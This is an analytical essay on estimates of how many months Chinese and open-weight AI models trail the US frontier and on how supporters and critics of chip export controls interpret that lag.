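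The remaining 0.9 months probably come from jumps in the frontier. The closed record stayed near GPT-5's level of 150 points until Gemini 3 Pro came out on November 18, 2025. Epoch AI looks for the most recent date on which the leader was no better than the open model, so an open model that has just passed that level is matched with November, not with GPT-5's release in August. The record then rose to 159.4 by April 23, 2026, a pace of more than 20 points a year. At that pace, eight points take less than five months. The average of 14 points a year since September 2024 is too slow for the period in which most of this gap opened.

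Jumps also affect the two measures at different times. When Kimi K2.6 came out on April 20, it was 6.1 points behind the record. Three days later, GPT-5.5 Pro widened the gap to 7.8 points. Dividing the gap by 14 points a year gives a lag that grew from 5.3 to 6.6 months in those three days. If the lag is instead counted from the date when Gemini 3 Pro matched Kimi's best-guess score, it grew only from 5.0 to 5.1 months, because GPT-5.5 Pro did not change that date.

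The estimated lag also depends on the method of averaging. For its earlier estimate, published in October 2025, Epoch AI averaged the lag over score levels instead of days and got 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3. Averaging over levels weights every point on the scale equally, while averaging over days gives more weight to long periods without a new open model, during which the lag keeps growing. The two estimates also cover different periods and use somewhat different tests of significance. The increase from about three months to four is therefore poor evidence that open models have fallen further behind.

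Six months is the better figure to compare with estimates based on best-guess scores, such as scaling01's. Four months is closer to the shortest lag the data do not clearly rule out.

### When the frontier speeds up

All these conversions become harder when the leader's pace changes. In an analysis of models up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that a line with a bend in April 2024 fitted the ECI frontier better than a straight one. The frontier rose by about 8 points a year before the bend and 15 after it. The 90% interval for the bend's date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3.1 times. A seven-point gap equals ten months at the old pace and 5.4 at the new one, so an analyst who applies today's rate to a model from 2023 will get a lag that is far too short.

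The score gap can grow even when the lag in months stays constant. A follower that stayed seven months behind would have been about five points behind at the old pace and nine at the new one.

The backward-looking lag is also slow to reflect a change in the leader's pace. Suppose both countries gain 14 points a year and the follower is six months behind, a gap of seven points. The leader then speeds up to 21 points a year while the follower's pace stays the same. Six months later the gap has grown to 10.5 points, but the backward-looking lag is still six months, because the follower has only just reached the level the leader had when it sped up. The lag starts to grow only after that. The forward-looking lag has already grown from six months to nine, because the follower needs nine months to gain 10.5 points at its current pace.

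The follower might then speed up too and stay six months behind permanently, with the score gap remaining at 10.5 points. If five ECI points still correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon, the leader would be able to handle tasks 4.3 times as long as the follower could, up from 2.6 times at first, even though the lag in months would be the same.

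## What the estimates from 2023 to 2026 show

Published estimates of how far Chinese or open-weight models trail the frontier range from about one month to 14 months. The table lists the main estimates. It includes open-weight models because the best of them have mostly come from China since the second half of 2024. The table lists the study of private and public benchmarks by its title, *How far behind are open models?* The newest estimate comes from AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, published on December 8, 2026. The Progress Index is a scale for comparing models over time, which Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026.

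| Model release or period | Estimator | Follower | US model at the same level | Tests | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2025 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese models | Various | ECI | 7 on average (4–14) |
| 2023–October 2025 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models | Various | ECI | 3 on average |
| January 2025 | Raschka | DeepSeek R1 | o1-preview | Progress Index | 4.3 |
| January–September 2025 | AISI | Leading open-weight models | Various | Hacking | 6–10 |
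| January–May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models | Various | ECI | 4 on average |
| 2026 | *How far behind are open models?* | Best open-weight models | Various | Private; public | 8–10; 4–6 |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 | Nine benchmarks in five fields | 8 |
| April 2026 | AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| June 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | Nine benchmarks in four fields | 6 |
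| June 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Hacking | 4 |
| June 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6; Opus 4.5 | Short hacking tasks; simulated network attacks | 4; 7 |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | ECI | 4.4–5.3 |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3 | Between Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2–1.6 |
| July 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3 | A model from April 2026 | Progress Index | 3.1 |
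| October 2026 | AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated network attacks | 4–5 |
| November 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | Progress Index | 2.1 |

Raschka measures the lag to the day a model's weights became public. AISI compares Kimi K3.1 Pro with a model from June but doesn't state a lag, so the estimate of four to five months comes from the release dates.

### China's standstill in late 2025

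According to Epoch AI, every model that has held the ECI record since 2023 came from the United States. The lag can grow quickly, as the scores behind Epoch's seven-month average show. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking scored 145.3 in July 2025, when o3, the first American model above that level, was 3.3 months old. Over about the next four months, Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek each released another leading model, and all three scored between 144.6 and 145.3. China's best score had hardly moved, so by December 1 the lag behind o3 had grown to 7.5 months. Meanwhile, the American record rose from 147.4 to 154.0, which widened the score gap from two points to almost nine.

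The margins of error are several points wide, so some real progress could have gone undetected. But CAISI also saw little improvement that autumn. In November, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model CAISI had tested, but it was only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1, released in August.

Epoch AI's seven-month average doesn't cover the Chinese models of 2026, starting with Kimi K2.5, which ended the standstill in January.

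### The two government institutes in 2026

CAISI's estimate of the overall lag fell from eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April to six for GLM-5.2 in June. The scores in CAISI's table make that improvement doubtful. On the seven benchmarks outside hacking that both models took, their scores were within about two points of each other, and V4 Pro was ahead on two of them. If the models were equally able, the lag should have grown by about two months, because GLM-5.2 came out that much later. GLM-5.2 scored 39% on hacking challenges against V4 Pro's 32%, but this probably explains only part of the difference. The rest may come from changes CAISI made to its benchmark suite between the two evaluations.

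AISI has better evidence of a change, though only in hacking. It reused 70 short tasks from earlier years so that it could compare results over time, and it gave every model five attempts at each. It found that open-weight models had trailed by six to ten months in 2025, but GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro trailed by four to seven. AISI treats the lag as time to prepare, when people who defend computer systems can use the strongest closed models before attackers get similar ones without safeguards.

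That upper limit of seven months is too low for AISI's simulated network attacks. V4 Pro did worse in them than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and behind the American frontier in hacking. However, AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it didn't adjust its setup to get the most out of them.

### Why a percentage is not a lag

Stanford University's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. Both figures compare scores at one date, so neither shows when American models were at China's present level.

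A percentage gap also depends on where the scale starts. On the ECI, Kimi K3 scored 157.3 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, a gap of 3.2%. If Epoch AI had set every score 100 points lower, the gap would be 8.3%, but Kimi K3 would still be about five months behind.

Arena's ratings have the same problem. If the leader had 1,500 points, a gap of 2.7% would be about 40 points, and voters would prefer the leader's answer 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut the gap to 1.6% without changing any votes.

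Tests scored from 0% to 100% have a fixed starting point, but a small gap may only mean that the test is saturated, as CAISI's mathematics tests are.

### Kimi K3 and the claim that the lead had gone

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. That day, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned that the model had been out for only hours and that early benchmarks might overstate how reliably it worked. A day later, Axios ran the headline "China just erased America's AI lead" and noted that American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-12-month lead. By July 18, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) described the lead as "all but erased".

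Some policy analysts agreed. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI". He argued that Kimi K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six- to eight-month lag, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* Shen (2026) reports in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts also spoke of a gap of "weeks".

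Some results supported "weeks" for Kimi K3, but the ECI put it about five months behind. Kimi K3 ranked third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind Fable 5, which was five weeks old, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one week old. It also led Arena's front-end coding test and, as scaling01 noted, was at the frontier in writing fast code for AI chips. Artificial Analysis (2026) found it cheaper than Claude Opus 4.8, at $0.94 per task against $1.80. The blogger thezvi, however, guessed in *On Kimi K3* that the lag was six months, and at least four, partly because Moonshot had run every benchmark at maximum effort, typically with far more tokens than Fable 5 or Sol used on similar tests.

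A week after the announcement, UK AISI and CAISI published their joint hacking results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading US models | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit-writing benchmark | 32% | 76% | 24% |
| Average progress in a simulated 32-step network attack | Step 17 | Step 28.5 | Step 11 |

The 76% that Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* is an average over unnamed American models. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven.

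The institutes did not convert these results into months, but scores CAISI published two weeks earlier give a rough minimum for the lag. On the same exploit-writing benchmark, GPT-5.5 scored 41%, well above Kimi K3's 32%. GPT-5.5 was nearly three months old when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, so the lag on this benchmark was probably longer than that. The comparison is rough because GLM-5.2 scored 21% in the earlier evaluation and 24% in the later one, which suggests the two evaluations differed slightly.

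The hacking results showed that China had not caught up in every field, but they did not disprove the coding rankings. They also showed progress, since Kimi K3 got six steps farther than GLM-5.2, which was only a month older. The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded that the results fit the earlier pattern, in which Chinese models gained ground but remained behind.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the lag in December 2026

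From late July, Chinese developers released only "Flash" models, which favor speed and low cost over maximum ability. In September and October, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and Google released Gemini 4 Argon. Despite earlier talk of a closed gap, many people in China began to think the gap had widened again, according to the commentator She Zongming (2026) in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*.

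Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23 and its weights on November 4. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot built the model on the same base as Kimi K3 and gave it much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for good results. The largest gains were in agent tasks. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that scores rose from 13% to 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but only from 47% to 52% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, and from 23% to 25% on a physics test.

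Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, three points behind Opus 5.5. Willison wrote that no open-weight model had come this close to the frontier before (*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Four days after the release, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced that version of the index, and the gap grew to 12 points, although neither model had changed.

In the new version, 60% of the index comes from tests with private questions or answers. The subjects changed too, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's weaker result does not show that it had done well before because Moonshot trained on public tests. Artificial Analysis removed GDPval-AA, a test of professional work on which Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra were nearly level, and added Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests agents on scientific research tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34% there, against 63% for GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot's own figures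 for an earlier version of that test show a similar gap, 38% against 68%, so the weakness was present before an outsider ran the test. Kimi K3.1 Pro also kept first place on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

Even on the new index, the gap depended on whether Kimi K3.1 Pro counted as an open-weight model. Its weights were still a week from release, and the best models with published weights were 26 points behind Opus 5.5. An article that week could therefore have reported that open-weight models were three, 12 or 26 points behind.

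Raschka used the Progress Index for comparisons over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. October 23 is the better date for comparing countries, because anyone could use Kimi K3.1 Pro from that day. The lag to that date was 52 days, or 1.7 months.

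The Progress Index may understate Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag. Kimi K3 was 2.8 months behind on that index when Moonshot announced it, but 4.4 months behind on the ECI under the same matching rule. Kimi K3.1 Pro might also be further behind on the ECI.

Without Chinese models, open models would have lagged closed ones by about six months instead of three, since the best American open-weight model was Amazon's Ergo.

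AISI's December results point to a longer lag in hacking. On three new simulations with stronger defenses, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which represented the closed frontier in June. Neither model completed the hardest simulation. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" since July while openly available models had become more capable. Maier notes that Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights, so the company could probably have released a version somewhat better at hacking.

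The latest figures for China, from Artificial Analysis' data and from AISI, therefore range from about two to five months, depending on the test. CAISI's overall estimate, which dates from GLM-5.2, and Epoch AI's average for China, which dates from 2025, are older.

### Is the lag growing or shrinking?

Several sources report that the lag is shrinking. AISI found that it shrank for hacking between 2025 and mid-2026. Cloutier and colleagues found that open models were taking less time to match the first leading model of each new era, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes open models as "getting closer" to the best closed ones. In contrast, *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and had grown since. Artificial Analysis wrote that open models "fall further behind" on its new index.

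The most interesting disagreement is between AISI and the 17-benchmark study, because each applied one method across time. In 2025, open models were close to the frontier in general ability but six to ten months behind in hacking. If the general lag then grew while the hacking lag shrank, the study and AISI could report opposite trends and both be right.

The trend also depends on the starting date. China's lag was unusually short when R1 came out, so a series that begins there will tend to show the lag growing, while one that begins in May 2024, when Epoch AI put the lag at 14 months, will show it shrinking. On the ECI, counted from the first American record holder above each model, the lag rose from 1.1 months for R1 to 8.5 for V4 Pro, then fell by half with Kimi K3 three months later.

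Raschka's figures for Chinese models look more like a steady decline, from 130 days for R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. But they measure the lag only on the day each model was released, so they leave out how it changes between releases. Kimi K3's lag would have grown from 95 days to 194 by November 3, the day before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. The lag of the best open-weight model may have been shorter if one of the autumn Flash models had passed Kimi K3. Still, the lag could change more between releases than the release-day figures fell from R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro.

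Differences in tests and methods can also change the estimated lag by as much as the trends in dispute. The midpoint of AISI's range fell by two and a half months. Switching from public to private tests adds about four months to the lag in the 17-benchmark study, and measuring Kimi K3 on the ECI instead of the Artificial Analysis index adds more than three. Epoch AI's stricter rule for catching up adds two. A comparison that changes the tests or the rule between two dates therefore can't establish a trend of this size.

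The best-supported trend is in hacking, where the lag had shrunk by mid-2026 and has changed little since. For general ability, the lag has risen and fallen with individual releases, and the evidence is too mixed to show a lasting trend. Kimi K3.1 Pro had one of the shortest lags on record, but one model is not enough evidence that China's pace has changed.

The frontier now moves faster, so a shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean a smaller difference in ability. As thezvi put it when Kimi K3 came out, "the months are denser now". Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed developers will pull ahead in some areas, possibly by training directly on feedback from their users. It calls the long-term outcome "more of an economics question rather than an ability one".

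## How the two camps read the same lag

Supporters and critics of the export controls mostly accept similar estimates of China's lag but disagree about whether the controls work. One reason is that "work" can mean at least four things: stopping China from reaching a capability, keeping a lead of some length, limiting how many models China can run, or slowing China's chip industry.

Hardly any supporters claim that the controls can stop China outright. When critics point to China's advanced models, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that favors the controls, replies that stopping China was never the goal. According to FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), the aim was to "slow, shrink, and degrade" China's progress, so late arrival is "exactly the intended outcome". Critics still often argue against the stronger claim. Chatham House's *AI export controls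 are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), for example, objects that chip controls alone will not prevent China from further developing advanced AI. The Internet Governance Project, a research group critical of the controls, observes that the debate has moved from whether the controls can contain China to how long they can delay it.

Some supporters of export controls want to keep a lead of a certain length, and in *2028* (2026) Anthropic hopes for 12 to 24 months. Other supporters care more about how much AI a country can serve. An Asia Society essay distinguishes building a good model from serving it to the world. After Z.ai released GLM-4.7, demand overwhelmed its servers, and the company cut daily new sign-ups for its coding product to 20% of their earlier number. A third goal is to slow the chip industry. McGuire (2025) told Congress that controls on chipmaking equipment are the most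 decisive leverage the United States has.

The table applies all four meanings to CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind.

| Meaning of "work" | What an eight-month lag shows |
|---|---|
| Stop China from reaching a capability | Failure, since China reached GPT-5's level |
| Keep a lead | Success if any lead counts, failure if the goal is 12 months |
| Limit how many models China can run | Nothing |
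| Slow China's chip industry | Nothing |

The eight months are a success by FDD's standard, which has no minimum, and fall short of Anthropic's, although both organizations support the controls.

### The containment argument

The containment camp holds that denying China advanced chips preserves a valuable American lead. It argues that compute drives capability, that the controls reduce China's compute, that China lags as a result, and that a lead of months matters when AI advances quickly.

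**Compute drives capability.** In *AI and the American Dream*, testimony for the Hudson Institute, David Feith (2026) told the Senate that talent, capital, energy and data all matter but that compute is likely to be decisive. Anthropic attributes most past gains in AI performance to more compute. It competes with the Chinese developers, so it stands to gain if they get fewer chips.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, disputed this premise in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Nvidia has an equally clear interest, since it wants to sell chips to China. Huang said that Anthropic had trained Mythos on a "fairly mundane" amount of compute, which China has in abundance, and that most advances in AI came from better algorithms. Anthropic answers that researchers need compute to discover those algorithms, and that a better algorithm achieves more on a larger cluster.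 Patel, who said he was playing devil's advocate, added that there is no point at which more compute stops helping.

Both sides may be right. China may have enough compute to train one model like Mythos, while American companies get there first because they have more. But we can't tell from this how many months of lag a shortage of compute causes. Patel cited estimates that China can produce only a tenth as much computing power as the United States. If so, China lags by months rather than years despite a tenfold disadvantage in production. Either other inputs make up for much of the shortage, or Chinese developers get a lot of compute from elsewhere.

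**The controls reduce China's compute.** In his December 2025 testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng. Liang said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Allen thinks it "possible, perhaps even likely" that China would have built the first cluster of a million AI chips without the controls.

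One objection is that Chinese companies have less to spend. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, blames the shortage of compute on limited capital as well as the controls. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Anthropic also writes that Chinese developers lack the revenue and capital to pay for enough compute. If that is right, they would have bought fewer chips than their American rivals even without the controls. A supporter of the controls could reply that budgets depend on what is for sale, and that Alibaba might have planned to spend more if it could have bought Nvidia's best chips.

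The other objection is smuggling. FDD replies that a black market "proves that export controls bite", and that smuggled chips come in small, irregular batches that are hard to build large systems from. Nine months later, Feith cited an estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total compute, which seems inconsistent with small batches. Smuggling shows that Chinese buyers want more chips than they can get legally, but not how much compute they still lack.

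**China lags as a result.** On July 15, 2026, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, put the American lead at six to nine months, as Seth reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (2026). Chhabra added that it could have been a year to 18 months if Chinese companies had not trained their models on the outputs of American ones, and the company called for tighter export controls. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 the next day. Within a week, Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, described a lead that had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. (Chow's newspaper, the *South China Morning Post*, belongs to Alibaba.)

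Almost everyone agrees that there is a lag, but they disagree about whether the controls made it longer. An article in Lawfare argues that three years of tightening "did not open a durable Chinese gap", and that it narrowed instead. Chow recalls that some experts put the American lead at three years or more in late 2022, which would make the narrowing dramatic. But on the ECI, a Chinese model passed GPT-4 after 14 months, so much of the apparent narrowing may come from those experts overestimating the lead.

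The containment camp replies that the gap would have closed without the controls. Anthropic writes that China would have had "all the ingredients" to match or surpass American AI. That could be true even if the lag had shrunk every year since 2022, but the lag itself is not evidence for it. Allen warns against relying on anecdotes to decide what would have happened with or without controls.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

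The last premise of the containment argument is that a lead of months matters. Anthropic's best example is Mythos Preview, which it gave some partners early access to. With the model's help, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure. A short head start can be valuable because attackers can't use a flaw that defenders have already fixed.

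Anthropic also claims that a military can field a new AI capability "in weeks, not years", and that a lead in AI is self-reinforcing because better models help to build their successors.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, rejects the first of these in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Ding has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, which have uses across the whole economy, and found that they spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. Ding says that Anthropic's "weeks" come from a discussion of the war in Ukraine, and that there is much evidence that people have overhyped AI in drones.

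The Internet Governance Project doubts that a lead of six or nine months would decide a war between the United States and China. It points to the war in Iran, where American superiority in chips, aircraft and intelligence did not bring down the government or keep the Strait of Hormuz open. Paul Triolo, whose essay *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* criticizes the controls, sees no evidence that generative AI has given any military a decisive new capability. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. This shows that the military is adopting AI, but not that a model six months newer would make much difference to it.

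Hacking is a better case for the containment camp because a small team with a good model can attack at once, without waiting for a large organization to change. Patel also stressed the number of AI hackers, since a million are more dangerous than a thousand and take far more chips to run. Ding is not convinced that AI will help attackers more than defenders, and notes that Mythos also found many of Mozilla's systems fairly well protected.

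The hardest claim to judge is that being ahead in AI makes it easier to get further ahead. One reader told Ding that the essay was too dismissive of self-improving AI, which would make electricity a poor comparison. Ding does consider this possibility, citing an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a while the team spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop". Ding argues that if a team of three needed time to adjust, an economy or an army will need far more. This is a good argument about how quickly organizations can use AI, but it is weaker against Anthropic's claim, which is mainly about research inside a few AI companies, where people are used to the tools.

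Anthropic also wants a long lead for safety reasons. If Chinese models are close behind, American companies may feel pressure to release new models without enough testing. Ding cites work by Armstrong and colleagues, who found that adding competitors makes a race more dangerous at low levels of capability but can make it safer at higher ones. This finding addresses Anthropic's argument only indirectly, because it concerns the number of competitors rather than the size of the lead. Ding argues more directly that tighter chip controls will hinder safety cooperation with China, which Anthropic also wants.

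The value of a few months depends on what people do with them. They help considerably with fixing software, provided that defenders get access and use it. There is little evidence yet that they would change the military balance.

### Different meanings of "diffusion"

The opposing camp holds that capability spreads despite the controls, and that the United States gains more from selling its technology than from withholding it. Its members often speak of "diffusion", but they use the word for different things:

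- *Spread between countries.* Chinese developers soon match what American ones can do. This is a claim about the lag.
- *Spread through an economy.* Businesses, hospitals and armies learn to use AI. Ding and Chatham House mostly mean this.
- *Spread of American products.* Developers around the world build on American chips and software. Huang means this.

A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others. Ding thinks that AI will spread slowly through every economy, and more slowly in China than in the United States. The share of businesses that use cloud computing, for example, is half as large in China. On this view a short lag is less alarming, because China would have trouble using an equally good model. That alone is not a reason to sell China chips.

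Anthropic also wants American AI to spread around the world, and counts global distribution among the main fronts of the competition. It differs from Huang over whether China should be one of the customers. The Biden administration's "AI diffusion" framework adds to the confusion because, despite its name, it would have restricted where chips could go.

### The diffusion argument

This camp's case also has four premises: Chinese models are close enough to the frontier, scarcity makes China more efficient and more self-reliant, lost sales weaken American companies, and using AI widely matters more than having the best model first.

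**Chinese models are close enough.** Triolo, a partner at the business consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, points to a constant stream of better Chinese models and asks, "What has been slowed and what has been the gain?" Many customers seem satisfied with the Chinese models. According to Lawfare, the share of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, rose from under 2% in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. FDD Action's *Secure Line Readout* (2026) has a lower figure for all AI use worldwide, about 30%, up from 1% a year earlier.

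The two figures cover different markets, but both show a large rise. Customers also choose on price, so the figures don't show that the models are equally capable. Anthropic notes that large companies still use Chinese open models less than the closed frontier ones. A model can be good enough for customer service and still be far behind in hacking, as Kimi K3 was. The premise holds for much ordinary business, but it doesn't address the security concerns that the US government gave as its main reason for the controls.

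**Scarcity makes China more efficient and more self-reliant.** Daniel Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, argues that the controls protected Huawei from foreign competition and convinced Chinese companies that they had to build their own technology. Castro is president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, whose supporters include corporations. Triolo similarly writes that every Chinese factory that cannot buy American chipmaking tools becomes an incubator for Chinese toolmakers. Chan finds the same pressure in software. DeepSeek and Moonshot have both redesigned the attention mechanism, the part of a model that relates words to each other, so that it uses much less compute and memory.

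Feith and Allen object that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and electric cars without comparable American controls. Selling to China and investing there can strengthen Chinese rivals too. Tesla brought more than 60 local suppliers into its global supply chain, which now serves Tesla's Chinese competitors. FDD adds that Beijing has been funding a domestic chip industry since 2014, years before the controls.

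These examples show that China would have tried to replace American chips anyway, but the controls could still have made a difference, and Allen's testimony contains some of the best evidence that they did. In 2018, the United States cut off the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE. The next year, the memory maker YMTC, which was not yet under any significant US controls, began a campaign to replace American technology, with more than 800 people working on it full time. Allen concludes that controls increased China's desire for self-sufficiency, which doesn't mean they increased its ability to achieve it. The controls give Chinese toolmakers more customers but also deny them American parts and expertise.

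The efficiency argument is also weaker because Chinese developers publish many of their methods, which American companies can then use on more chips. Efficiency can help China stay closer to the frontier than its compute would suggest, but it's unlikely to cancel the American advantage in compute.

**Lost sales weaken American companies.** The Internet Governance Project cites research by Federal Reserve economists on export controls since 2010. The affected American companies lost about $1 billion each in market value, or $158 billion in total, and their revenue fell by 8.9% on average. These figures cover far more than AI chips, and a lower share price doesn't necessarily mean less research.

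Supporters of the controls reply that other customers buy the chips and tools. FDD points to Nvidia's valuation of roughly $4 trillion. Allen quotes the finance chief of ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, as saying that the company plans for worldwide demand and that it doesn't matter which country the factories are in.

Huang's deeper worry is about software. He told Patel that half of the world's AI developers are in China, and that if they design their open models for Huawei's chips, those models will run best on Chinese hardware wherever they are used. Patel replied that Anthropic already runs its models on three different kinds of chip, and that selling cars and phones to China had not locked in Chinese buyers. Huang answered that computing platforms are much harder to replace than cars.

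Patel also thought Huang contradicted himself by arguing both that Nvidia would beat Huawei in China because its chips are better, and that China would build the same AI without Nvidia. Huang replied that buyers who cannot get the better product take the only one they can. This explains the buyers' choices, but not why better chips wouldn't lead to better Chinese models. When Patel pressed the point, Huang conceded that selling chips would give China more compute, but argued that the benefits to American industry were worth it. By then they disagreed less about facts than about whether those benefits outweighed the risk of giving China more compute.

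It's also unclear whether lifting the controls would bring the sales back. Castro acknowledges that Chinese agencies and industry associations have often opposed a return to American suppliers even when Washington relaxed the rules. According to Feith, China had received no H200s as of April, although President Trump had approved their sale in December. So the controls may have lost American companies a market that they cannot now recover.

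Not every chip company wants looser rules. The Internet Governance Project, citing Reuters, describes the memory maker Micron as a driving force behind the MATCH Act, a bill to tighten the controls on chipmaking equipment. Micron would presumably benefit if its Chinese rivals had more trouble buying this equipment.

**Using AI widely matters more than having the best model first.** Ding and Chatham House both hold that countries gain wealth and power mainly by putting a technology to work. But the Asia Society essay uses the same premise to argue that limiting China's chips matters more, even if the lag between the best models is zero, because serving AI to hundreds of millions of people takes an enormous number of chips.

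This is a strong reply, though open weights are a partial way around it. A company in Japan or Kenya can download a Chinese model and run it on hardware it owns or rents, so the model can spread without using any of China's chips. But the Chinese developer may earn little from such use, and businesses inside China still need chips there.

### Positions between the camps

Chan accepts part of each argument. Chan told Congress that the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up China's chip industry in the medium and long term. "Export controls are not a panacea, but they have bought us some time," Chan said, according to the Coalition for a Prosperous America. Chan would keep the controls but put most of the effort into American energy supply, open models and compute for university research. Chan also thinks the United States and China are running several races at once,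 with China concentrating on efficiency, adoption and robots.

Others hold views closer to the middle. Chatham House wants to add controls on cloud access and the use of frontier models, because chips alone are no longer a reliable chokepoint. Triolo would replace fixed limits with a sliding scale, so that China could buy older chips as the frontier advances. Even Huang said the United States should always have the best chips first. Allen, who credits the controls with helping to preserve the American lead, also says they have at different times "both helped and hindered Chinese firms".

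If Chan is right, the choice of policy depends on when AI will matter most. A few years' delay is worth a lot if the decisive advances come by 2028, as Anthropic expects. If they take ten years or more, as Ding thinks possible, China may have its own chip industry by the time the lead becomes important.

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) accepts that a strict blockade might have made sense if AI far beyond human ability were close and only the best American chips could produce it. But it argued in February that progress had reached a plateau, which was wrong. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview less than six weeks later, and between November and April the ECI frontier rose faster than its average rate since 2024. This rapid progress removes the commentary's main reason for thinking that superintelligence isn't near, though it doesn't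 prove that it is. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser and a fierce critic of the H200 sales, agrees that much depends on how close superintelligence is.

### Why both readings survive any result

When the lag shrinks, each camp can say it was right. In May 2026 Anthropic called the controls "incredibly successful" and proposed tightening them, blaming smuggling, foreign data centers and the copying of American models for how close China was to the frontier. Lawfare concluded from the same narrow gap that the controls had failed and may even have helped China catch up.

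Both camps could also explain a growing lag. In November 2026, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described a sudden squeeze on Chinese developers. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggested that the lag could reach nine months. If it does, supporters can say that the controls are finally working, while critics can say that Chinese companies were short of money anyway or that the setback is temporary. Castro already concedes that the controls have delayed Chinese projects, but writes that "delays are not the same as strategic success".

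A nine-month lag would not be unusual, because Epoch AI's estimates since 2023 range from four to 14 months. Its cause would also be hard to identify. According to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026), the new rule on foreign data centers is delaying Z.ai's GLM-5.5, but so are new measures by OpenAI and Anthropic against the copying of their models.

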